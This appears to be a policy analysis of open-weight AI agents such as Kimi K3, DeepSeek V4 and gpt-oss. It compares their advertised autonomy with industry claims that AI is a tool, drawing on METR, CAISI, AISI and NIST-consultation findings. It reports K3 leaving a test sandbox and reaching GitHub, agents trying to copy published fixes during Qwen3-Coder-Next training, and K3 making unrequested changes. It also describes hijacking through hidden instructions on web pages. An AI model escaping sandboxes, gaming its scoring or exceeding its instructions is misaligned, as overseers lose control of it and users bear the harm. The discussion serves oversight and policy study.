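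In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within that range, so a small change in the model's success rate could change the figure a lot.

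The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters less when comparing an open model with a closed one, since it would affect both.

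### How far behind are the open-weight models?

METR has published much less about open-weight models than about closed ones. In 2025 it tested six models from DeepSeek and Qwen and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had roughly the autonomous capabilities of leading models from late 2024. It later tested gpt-oss-120b and K2 Thinking. But after K2 Thinking was added in November 2025, the update log on METR's page lists eight new closed models and no open-weight ones through May 2026, although Moonshot released K2.5 and K2.6 and DeepSeek released V4 in that period.

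Such gaps have practical causes. METR says it has limited capacity and gives priority to tests that help assess risks from autonomy. To test an open model, it also has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep data, because some of the tasks are private. Because of the gap, these measurements can't confirm or refute Moonshot's claims about K2.6's 13-hour run.

| Model | Weights | METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
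|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's mid-2025 models | Open | About level with leading models of late 2024 | |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figures are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

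METR published newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement and has no easily checked answer.

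In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that leading US models tend to be about eight months ahead of leading Chinese ones. If that lag applied to time horizons, which CAISI didn't measure, the Chinese models would be a little over two doublings behind, with a horizon between a quarter and a fifth as long. When the best US model could complete a 40-hour task half the time, the best Chinese model would have the same success rate on a task of eight or nine hours.

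That would still be a great deal of autonomy, much more than GPT-5 had in 2025. It would make the length of Moonshot's and Alibaba's showcase runs believable, but it also suggests that such runs would often fail.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025. CAISI compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

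The choice of models limits what the evaluation shows about advertised autonomy. DeepSeek had marketed only V3.1 as a step toward agents, and the original R1 did not support tool calls at release. The US group also included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the evaluation was more a comparison of countries than of open and closed models.

CAISI also has a national interest in the result. The evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" which showed that "American AI dominates". In one evaluation of Chinese models, CAISI (2025) measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. These are reasons to examine the choice of models and tests closely, but they don't show that the measurements are wrong.

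CAISI took some care to be fair to the developer when it tested V4, running the weights itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the one that preserves the model's reasoning. To rule out a faulty set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That check shows that the model was running properly, but it doesn't establish whether the harness suited the model, which had mattered for V3.2 on Terminal-Bench.

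CAISI ran the agent tests in a simple standard harness with limited budgets of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and a million each for PortBench and a set of hacking challenges. These limits make comparisons between models fairer and cheaper. But V4's context window alone holds a million tokens, so the tests couldn't show whether the model can work productively for a day. A model that needs many tokens to reach a good answer may also look weaker than it would with a larger budget.

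### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

The joint assessment of K3 tests something closer to the advertised autonomy. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published it as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model. In one of the two tests, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and gets no help after that.

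The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
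| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%.

The single complete attack is good evidence that K3 can carry out a long task alone. Without being told how to proceed, it completed a series of dependent steps that would take an expert more than two working days. But it failed to finish in the other nine attempts, so a user could not have relied on it to complete the attack.

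Small differences in reliability compound over so many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each one 93% of the time would finish the attack about 10% of the time. To finish 65% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others, but the calculation shows how a model that performs almost as well as its rivals on short tasks can do much worse on long ones.

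Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The numbers of completed attacks are therefore not enough to determine how large the gap is. K3 was probably well behind, though, because it also trailed in average steps and on ExploitBench.

The evaluators call the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models. They also switched off the US models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers, to measure the most those models could do.

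The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers had made sure that a route through it existed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Both tests measure hacking ability, and a model could be better or worse at running a long software project.

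Open-weight models have improved since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that this was AISI's first public analysis of the gap. AISI says the new result suggests that the gap has held roughly steady since July, while open models have become more capable.

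### Do the agents stay within their instructions?

A model can finish a long task and still do things its user didn't want. One cause is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to book a room there. CAISI warns that a hijacked agent might send out the user's private data or download and run malicious code. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

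This is the clearest outside evidence that some open-weight agents don't stay within their users' instructions, but it doesn't show that releasing weights causes the problem. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training, even in models that anyone can download.

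CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. In a hijacking, though, the user is the victim and can use the harness's approval rules for protection.

Long unattended runs make hijacking more likely. K3 ran more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches to build its website on the history of specialised chips. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions. An agent that reads 2,800 pages then has about a 24% chance of meeting at least one such page, compared with about 0.3% for an agent that reads 28. The outcome then depends on whether the model obeys the instructions and whether a supervisor notices in time.

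An agent can also cross a boundary without an attacker. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had left a misconfigured test environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) compares the incident with cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that it led to a dispute over guardrails and how the sandbox was set up.

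Tests that score only the result can easily miss this kind of behaviour. METR has people review runs in which an agent may have cheated to get a high score, and corrects the scores where necessary. Without this review, breaking the rules could count as success and make a model look more autonomous than it is.

The overstepping that Moonshot warns about is even harder to detect, because it can happen without cheating or an attacker, and the finished work can still pass every test. To measure how often it happens, an evaluator would have to give agents tasks whose easiest solution goes beyond what the user asked for, and score the unrequested changes separately from the result.

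## Do the release materials contradict the claim that AI is a tool?

The release materials only partly contradict the claim that AI is a tool. The developers' wording is consistent with AI having no goals of its own, and it doesn't address the argument about marginal risk. But it undermines Meta's argument that users are responsible because they control what a model produces. The descriptions of AI as autonomous and as a tool also come mostly from different organisations. Moonshot and Alibaba advertise the most autonomy, while Meta and the Abundance Institute most plainly called AI a tool. Nvidia argues for open models in Washington while presenting AI as a worker, and Hugging Face promotes long-running agents although its own researchers have argued against building fully autonomous ones.

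### Two sentences about K3 and gpt-oss

In its K3 launch post, Moonshot AI writes: "Operating with minimal human oversight, it can sustain long engineering sessions". The rest of the sentence adds that K3 can navigate huge codebases and orchestrate terminal tools. K3 is the subject of every verb, people appear only in the adjective "human", and the "tools" are programs that K3 directs. But Moonshot doesn't claim that K3 picks its own projects. Somebody still assigns the engineering work and, since oversight is minimal rather than absent, may check on it occasionally.

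That person no longer sees each step. Suppose K3 makes 1,000 tool calls while speeding up a company's payroll program, and an engineer checks 20 at random. If one call deletes records that the final tests don't cover, the engineer has a 2% chance of seeing it. Approving every call in advance would give the engineer a chance to stop the deletion, but the engineer would have to read 1,000 requests.

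OpenAI writes that the gpt-oss models "are designed to be used within agentic workflows". In this description, OpenAI is the designer, an outside developer is the user, and the model is part of something that developer owns. A manufacturer could describe an electric motor the same way. OpenAI adds in the model card that the people who build on the models will "make and implement their own decisions" about keeping their systems safe.

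Many openness advocates want responsibility divided roughly this way. But the user in OpenAI's sentence is the developer who builds the workflow. Someone who types a request into the finished product may not know what the developer has allowed the model to do.

Either sentence could describe either model. K3 is also designed for agentic workflows, and OpenAI mentions no human oversight of the 28 browsing calls gpt-oss-120b made. So the wording alone can't establish a contradiction. Whether there is one depends on what the models do and on what each claim in the policy submissions requires.

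### Can a model choose its steps without having goals?

The release materials are fairly consistent with the claim that AI has no goals of its own. In the launch posts, developers advertise planning and persistence, not desires, and a person usually supplies the task.

Even critics of autonomous agents accept much of this. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out that philosophers commonly explain an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and reasons. They suggest that AI agents lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency, because these systems aren't known to have such mental states. They therefore discuss autonomy instead, since a system can run unsupervised whether or not it intends anything.

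The technical reports are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is a tool than the launch posts are. During Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, agents kept trying to reach GitHub and copy the published fix, although the team was trying to stop them. People wrote the scoring rule under which copying scored well, so the behaviour has a human origin, but it served no purpose that any person had in mind. That differs from a fault in an ordinary tool such as a camera, which may take poor pictures if it is badly designed but doesn't search for a way around the photographer's settings.

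The K3 launch post contains a milder case. Moonshot warns that K3 may make decisions "on the user's behalf", which means that the model can fill in parts of the goal when the instruction is vague, possibly including details the user would have cared about.

### Who is responsible for a step nobody saw?

Meta's argument about responsibility suits a chatbot better than an agent. A chatbot's output affects the world only after the user has read it and decided what to do with it. An agent can change files or send messages before its user has read any of its output.

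Longer runs make this gap larger. According to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, each increase in the Kimi models' working time "widens the interval between human check-ins". If users neither foresee nor approve the steps a model takes in that interval, it is hard to argue that they are responsible because they controlled those steps.

The warning about K3 complicates this because it gives users notice. An engineer who has read it knows that K3 may do something unexpected and can limit the model's access beforehand. Moonshot AI asks users to write firm boundaries into K3's instructions, which makes them responsible for preventing trouble. The claim that AI is a tool would also make them responsible, but here the justification is that they have been warned. That justification is weaker for people who read only the model card, which omits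 the warning.

Some existing security rules also fit agents badly. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST consulted the public on securing AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 of the comments and reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both found current federal definitions of a security incident unsuited to an authorised agent that causes harm. In such a case nobody has broken in, and the agent may have used only the access its owner gave it. If companies that sell agents see a gap here, the user's actions can't fully explain what went wrong.

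### Is use still the main source of risk?

Chilson and Whitehair call the use of AI "the primary driver of benefits and risks", arguing against the idea that the main driver is whether a model is open or closed. This is more defensible than claiming that use alone determines risk, and the release materials don't refute it.

The release materials do show that risk depends on the model as well as how it is used. Suppose two companies give their models the same permissions and ask for the same repair to a failing test. One model changes a line, while the other, K3, upgrades a software library across the whole project. The use is identical, so the extra risk comes from the model. CAISI provides real evidence of the same kind, since it gave different models the same tests and found that DeepSeek's were easier to hijack than leading US ones.

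It is unclear how much the model contributes compared with how it is used, partly because Moonshot hasn't reported how often K3 oversteps. Permissions can also outweigh any tendency in the weights, since K3 can't upgrade anything if it can only read files.

Developers treat some risks as belonging to the model. OpenAI filtered harmful material, particularly hazardous biological knowledge, out of gpt-oss's training text before anyone had used the model. It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. Moonshot similarly removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. Both decisions are hard to explain if the risk lies only in what users do, though neither shows that the law should require such filtering.

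Chilson and Whitehair's comparison with electricity also does not hold for the authority to recall products, which they list among the protections against dangerous uses of electricity. A regulator could order a company to withdraw an unsafe agent product, but no recall can reach every copy of an open-weight model.

The comments to NIST suggest a way to keep regulation near the point of use without relying on the claim that AI is a tool. Wallsten and Lam found that most respondents wanted NIST to add guidance on agents to its existing security frameworks. Several respondents, including the search company Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike, argued that at least one fixed control should sit outside the model. In the payroll example, that could be a rule in the harness that blocks every deletion until an engineer approves it. Chilson and Whitehair should like that the rule works with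 whatever model the company has installed, but it operates before any harm occurs, and they prefer the law to act afterwards.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has moved some way in this direction. Its *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) accepts that AI security ranges from ordinary software fixes to "complex behavioral safeguards". Simple tools such as hammers don't need safeguards of that kind. The institute still makes deregulatory requests, for antitrust protection for rival developers that cooperate on security and for regulatory sandboxes in which companies can test products under supervision. It evidently saw no conflict between wanting behavioural safeguards and wanting light regulation.

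### "The user sets the goal and grants the access"

This reply is accurate for most of the showcase runs. People gave K3 its chip-design task and installed the software it used. Consensys' *AI agents are handling real money* (2026), which summarises the blockchain company's comment to NIST, describes agents as "software with delegated authority". On this view, the main danger is abuse of that authority, so the remedy is to delegate less of it.

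But the access users grant usually covers far more than they have in mind. Wallsten and Lam mention a scenario from Docusign, a maker of contract-signing software, in which an agent goes ahead with a $1 million renewal without a human checkpoint. The company using the agent had presumably made the mistake possible by letting it handle renewals, but that doesn't establish who decided this contract was worth another $1 million.

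It is also odd to delegate authority to a tool. People delegate authority to employees, lawyers and estate agents because those people will have to make choices that nobody can specify in advance. An employer is often liable for an employee's mistakes, so comparing the model to an employee may lead to the same legal result that Meta wanted, but it doesn't treat the model as a tool like a camera.

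Outsiders can also take over the authority a user delegates to an agent. Wallsten and Lam report that two research organisations cited attacks that got past defences against hijacking and jailbreaking more than 90% of the time. A user who gives an agent access to a mailbox has not agreed to let a stranger control the agent through a web page.

### "Autopilots work unattended and people still call them tools"

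The history of the word supports this reply. Mitchell and colleagues quote Aristotle, who imagined instruments that worked by themselves, either on command or "by intelligent anticipation", and still called them instruments. Modern agents work in both ways. Kimi K2 planned its London trip on command, while the always-on agents in the K2.6 post respond to alerts and calendar entries without a new request.

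An agent can be a tool in the broad sense of something people make and use for their own ends. But that sense doesn't support Meta's conclusion. If a tool can do its own work by anticipating what is needed, calling something a tool doesn't show that its user controlled what it did.

Autopilots also differ from coding agents. In its basic modes, an autopilot holds the heading and altitude a pilot has selected. Pilots know what it will try to do, and trained people monitor it. K3, by contrast, may respond to an unclear instruction by changing something its user never mentioned.

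Treating K3 like an autopilot under the law would mean a good deal of regulation, so the comparison is also a weak argument against rules on models. Aviation authorities approve autopilots before airlines can rely on them, and set standards for both the equipment and its operators.

Human checks can be vital even when everyone agrees that a machine is a tool. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing several warning systems. The computers had no goals, and the danger came from how much people might have let them decide.

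### "Launch posts exaggerate"

The release materials do contradict the claim, at least about reliability. When British and American evaluators tested K3, it completed only one of ten simulated network attacks. Hugging Face, which has an interest in promoting open models, acknowledged in its launch-day post about V4, *DeepSeek-V4*, that running a leading open model as an agent "breaks in predictable ways". The model stops and the user has to prompt it again, the run outgrows the available memory, or tool calls get worse halfway through a long task.

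An agent like that still involves a person, if only to restart it. According to Wallsten and Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, one of the filings' calls for better testing. By that standard, running K3 in a power station with minimal oversight would be reckless, whatever the launch post suggests.

But an unreliable agent isn't necessarily under its user's control. An agent that fails in the sixth hour may already have changed hundreds of files without its user's approval, just as it would have in a successful run. Exaggeration therefore weakens the developers' claims about what agents can finish, but it does little to support the claim that AI is a tool.

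There is also evidence that some of the praise is sincere. Hugging Face's post reports a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers who used V4-Pro in their daily work. Of these, 52% thought it was ready to replace their main coding model, and another 39% leaned that way. They were DeepSeek's own staff, and the question wasn't about unattended work, but using the model every day gave them a good basis for judging whether it works.

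The reply depends on today's agents performing poorly, so it will probably get weaker with time and needs revisiting with every release. K3.1 Pro came out only three months after K3 and performed about as well on AISI's newer simulated networks as a leading closed model from June.

### "Marginal risk doesn't depend on AI being a tool"

This is right, and it is the best reply openness advocates have. OpenAI and Moonshot both argued from marginal risk without having to play down their models' autonomy. OpenAI did so in the same model card that describes gpt-oss as agentic, and Moonshot did so for K3.1 Pro.

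The advertised autonomy changes which comparison is fair. In 2024, openness advocates mostly compared language models with search engines, because both supply information. A search engine can show a criminal what a convincing phishing email looks like, but an agent might look up a company's staff, write to each of them and answer the replies. The fair comparison for an agent is therefore with other agents the criminal could already get, including closed ones.

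*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, notes that agents carry many of the risks of their underlying models and add others. Finding that a model gives away little dangerous information is therefore not enough to show that an agent built on it adds little risk, which requires testing the agent itself.

Meta's advice about defending the recipient still works well against phishing by agents. But a second login step does less against an agent that finds a new software flaw and so doesn't need a password.

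### Do the Chinese developers make the tool claim?

In the release materials compared here, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek don't use the claim that AI is a tool to argue that governments should leave models alone. Alibaba called Qwen3-Coder "a valuable tool" in 2025, but it meant this as praise. At a product launch in May 2026, it said AI was moving from a tool to a digital workforce. That comes close to denying that AI is a tool, though Alibaba was addressing customers, not legislators.

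Moonshot's defence of K3.1 Pro comes closest to a policy argument, but a company could defend releasing a fully autonomous agent in the same way. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in *Nature* that further training can undo a public model's protections, which fits poorly with the idea that risk depends only on use.

Wallsten and Lam list no filings from any of the three companies in the NIST consultation. This shows very little, since Chinese companies deal mainly with regulators in Beijing and have less reason to answer a US agency. Their launch posts contradict only other people's submissions, and it would be unfair to hold them to a claim that Meta made in Washington in 2024.

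### OpenAI, Meta and Mistral

OpenAI publishes agentic open-weight models and lobbies on openness, and its positions in the two roles are reasonably consistent. It tested harmful versions of gpt-oss, much as it had advised in its comment to NTIA, and none of its arguments about responsibility depends on the word "tool". It is fairer to criticize OpenAI for naming autonomy as a danger and then testing gpt-oss for it only indirectly.

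Meta made the strongest claim that AI is a tool, so claiming autonomy for its models would undermine its position more than the other developers'. When it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that the most intelligent systems need to be able to take actions as well as converse. This is an ambition, and a modest one compared with K3's two-day run, but it fits poorly with Meta's camera comparison, since a camera takes no actions until somebody presses the button. However, Meta made that comparison when discussing copyright, and a company can consistently think that users author their pictures and that agents need closer supervision.

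Chilson and Whitehair note that Meta's licence terms for its Llama models prohibited certain uses, such as spam, while Mistral, a French developer, released models under the Apache 2.0 licence with no specific restrictions. Meta's terms apply its view that AI is a tool, since they bind the people who use the model. But a rule for users is of little help if an agent sends spam because it misunderstood a request to "get the word out".

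Mistral has also marketed a model as agentic while favoring regulation of how AI is used. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in 2023, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should cover applications of AI and not the underlying models. In May 2025 the company introduced Devstral, which has open weights, as an agentic model for software engineering. These positions are compatible, because a coding agent is an application that a regulator could supervise. They are harder to reconcile if a dangerous tendency is in the weights and appears in every application built on them.

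### Nvidia's workers

The contrast is sharpest at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on and publishes open models called Nemotron. The bibliography of *No Second Run* (2026) lists two Nemotron reports whose titles describe the models as being for "agentic reasoning" and "agentic AI".

In October 2025 NVIDIA held a conference in Washington for an audience that included policymakers, according to Axios' *Nvidia's D.C. moment* (2025). In the keynote, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented AI as a worker rather than a tool. A panel at the conference argued for open models, and NVIDIA's account of the event describes the panel's message to policymakers as "unambiguous": openness makes AI more resilient, innovative and trustworthy.

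The panellist Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia argued that the big danger of closed systems is about control, and that AI is inherently safer in the open because it is "a technology about ideas". This argument works well for a model considered as a body of knowledge, since more people can inspect and criticise it once it is public, but it is less convincing for a model considered as a worker, because training records don't show what the model did after it was put to work.

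The release materials don't strictly contradict the panel's arguments, which don't require AI to be a tool. Nvidia doesn't claim that AI is a tool in its case for openness. It also profits from promoting both open models and busy agents, because both need chips.

Huang's forecasts suggest that using AI agents as workers would leave little room for human approval. *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he envisions Nvidia having 75,000 people and 7.5 million agents in ten years, or 100 agents per person. If every agent asked for one approval every ten minutes, each employee would receive 600 requests an hour, or one every six seconds, so most of the agents would have to act without asking.

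Huang sounds different when reassuring employees. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s advice to workers scared of AI*, Burleigh (2026) reports that he told them they were confusing their jobs with the tools they use to do them. Here Huang puts the person in charge of the work again, though he doesn't quite call AI a tool.

### Hugging Face and fully autonomous agents

Hugging Face is more openly divided. Four of its employees, including Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier led the paper that proposed model cards, wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They observe that the new agents are built on the premise that programs need not be "human-controlled tools". Their main finding is that risks to people grow as users cede control, and they define five levels of agent by who decides what.

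| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions to run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

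Feng and colleagues define levels of autonomy by the user's role, whereas Mitchell and colleagues' top level depends on whether a model can write and run new code. Taken literally, that would include most coding agents, including K3 when it builds a compiler. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a model confined to a well-built sandbox is not fully autonomous, though the same model may be if it has unrestricted access to a computer and the internet.

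Mitchell and colleagues argue that the top level of autonomy, at which an agent writes its own code, brings no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. If an agent can only combine functions its developers chose, the developers can, for example, block it from contacting third parties, but an agent that writes its own code may create a way to do so that they didn't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control and can refuse an action.

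Some researchers think that building fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence, or that very capable AI could offset human error and help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it, should leave people with some control.

*AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, on Hugging Face's website, makes a version of the recommendation. The same website has a post welcoming DeepSeek's V4 as one of the best candidates for agentic work. That post describes a model that stops and needs another prompt as a fault for engineers to fix. By the reasoning of the 2025 paper, the same pause gives a person a chance to look at the work and change course. Both can be right, because a random halt is a poor substitute for a planned approval step, but engineers who remove the halts should add some approval steps.

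Hugging Face also lobbies a great deal. Its list of policy work has more than 20 entries for US bodies since 2022, including a statement by Mitchell to a Senate forum. A month after the paper on autonomous agents came out, Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) argued that open systems make AI more efficient, more reliable to adopt and more secure. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it runs what the submission describes as the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems.

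Arguing for open models and against full autonomy is consistent, but it raises a practical problem. Hugging Face distributes weights that anyone can put into a harness with no limits, and only the person running the harness can keep the researchers' preferred safeguard in place.

### Criticism from both camps

Direct criticism of organisations for using both descriptions seems to be scarce. Most commentators attack one description or the other.

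The clearest defence of the word "tool" is a reply to Huang's keynote. *Jet Planes for the Mind* (O'Reilly, 2025) disagrees with Huang and argues that it is better for people to think of AI as a tool than as a worker. Tim O'Reilly is a publisher and a long-standing supporter of open-source software. Because his argument is about how to treat AI, someone could accept it and still believe that K3 works for two days without supervision. They might then want to change how people use K3.

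Mitchell has criticised the opposite habit of treating full autonomy as a selling point. Soon after the 2025 paper appeared, the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect released an agent called Manus and advertised it as fully autonomous. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell calls it an example of the concerns raised in the paper.

Critics of open weights usually have a different objection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, headed one section of his review of K3 "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The objection that nobody can take back released weights would apply even if everyone agreed that K3 was a tool. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, also answered NIST's consultation. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) names autonomous agents among the systems whose risks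 the institute works to reduce.

The camps disagree less about agents than their slogans suggest. In NIST's review of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats. Wallsten and Lam also found that respondents treated agents as categorically different from both chatbots and traditional software, because agents act on delegated authority and take many unsupervised steps at machine speed.

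Part of the reason may be that the two consultations asked about different things. In 2024, NTIA asked about model weights and used a definition of AI in which people supply the objectives. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* concerns systems "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions". OpenAI and Hugging Face answered both consultations. Meta and the Abundance Institute, which had relied most on the word "tool" in 2024, aren't among the respondents that Wallsten and Lam list, so the roundup doesn't show whether either would call an agent a tool.
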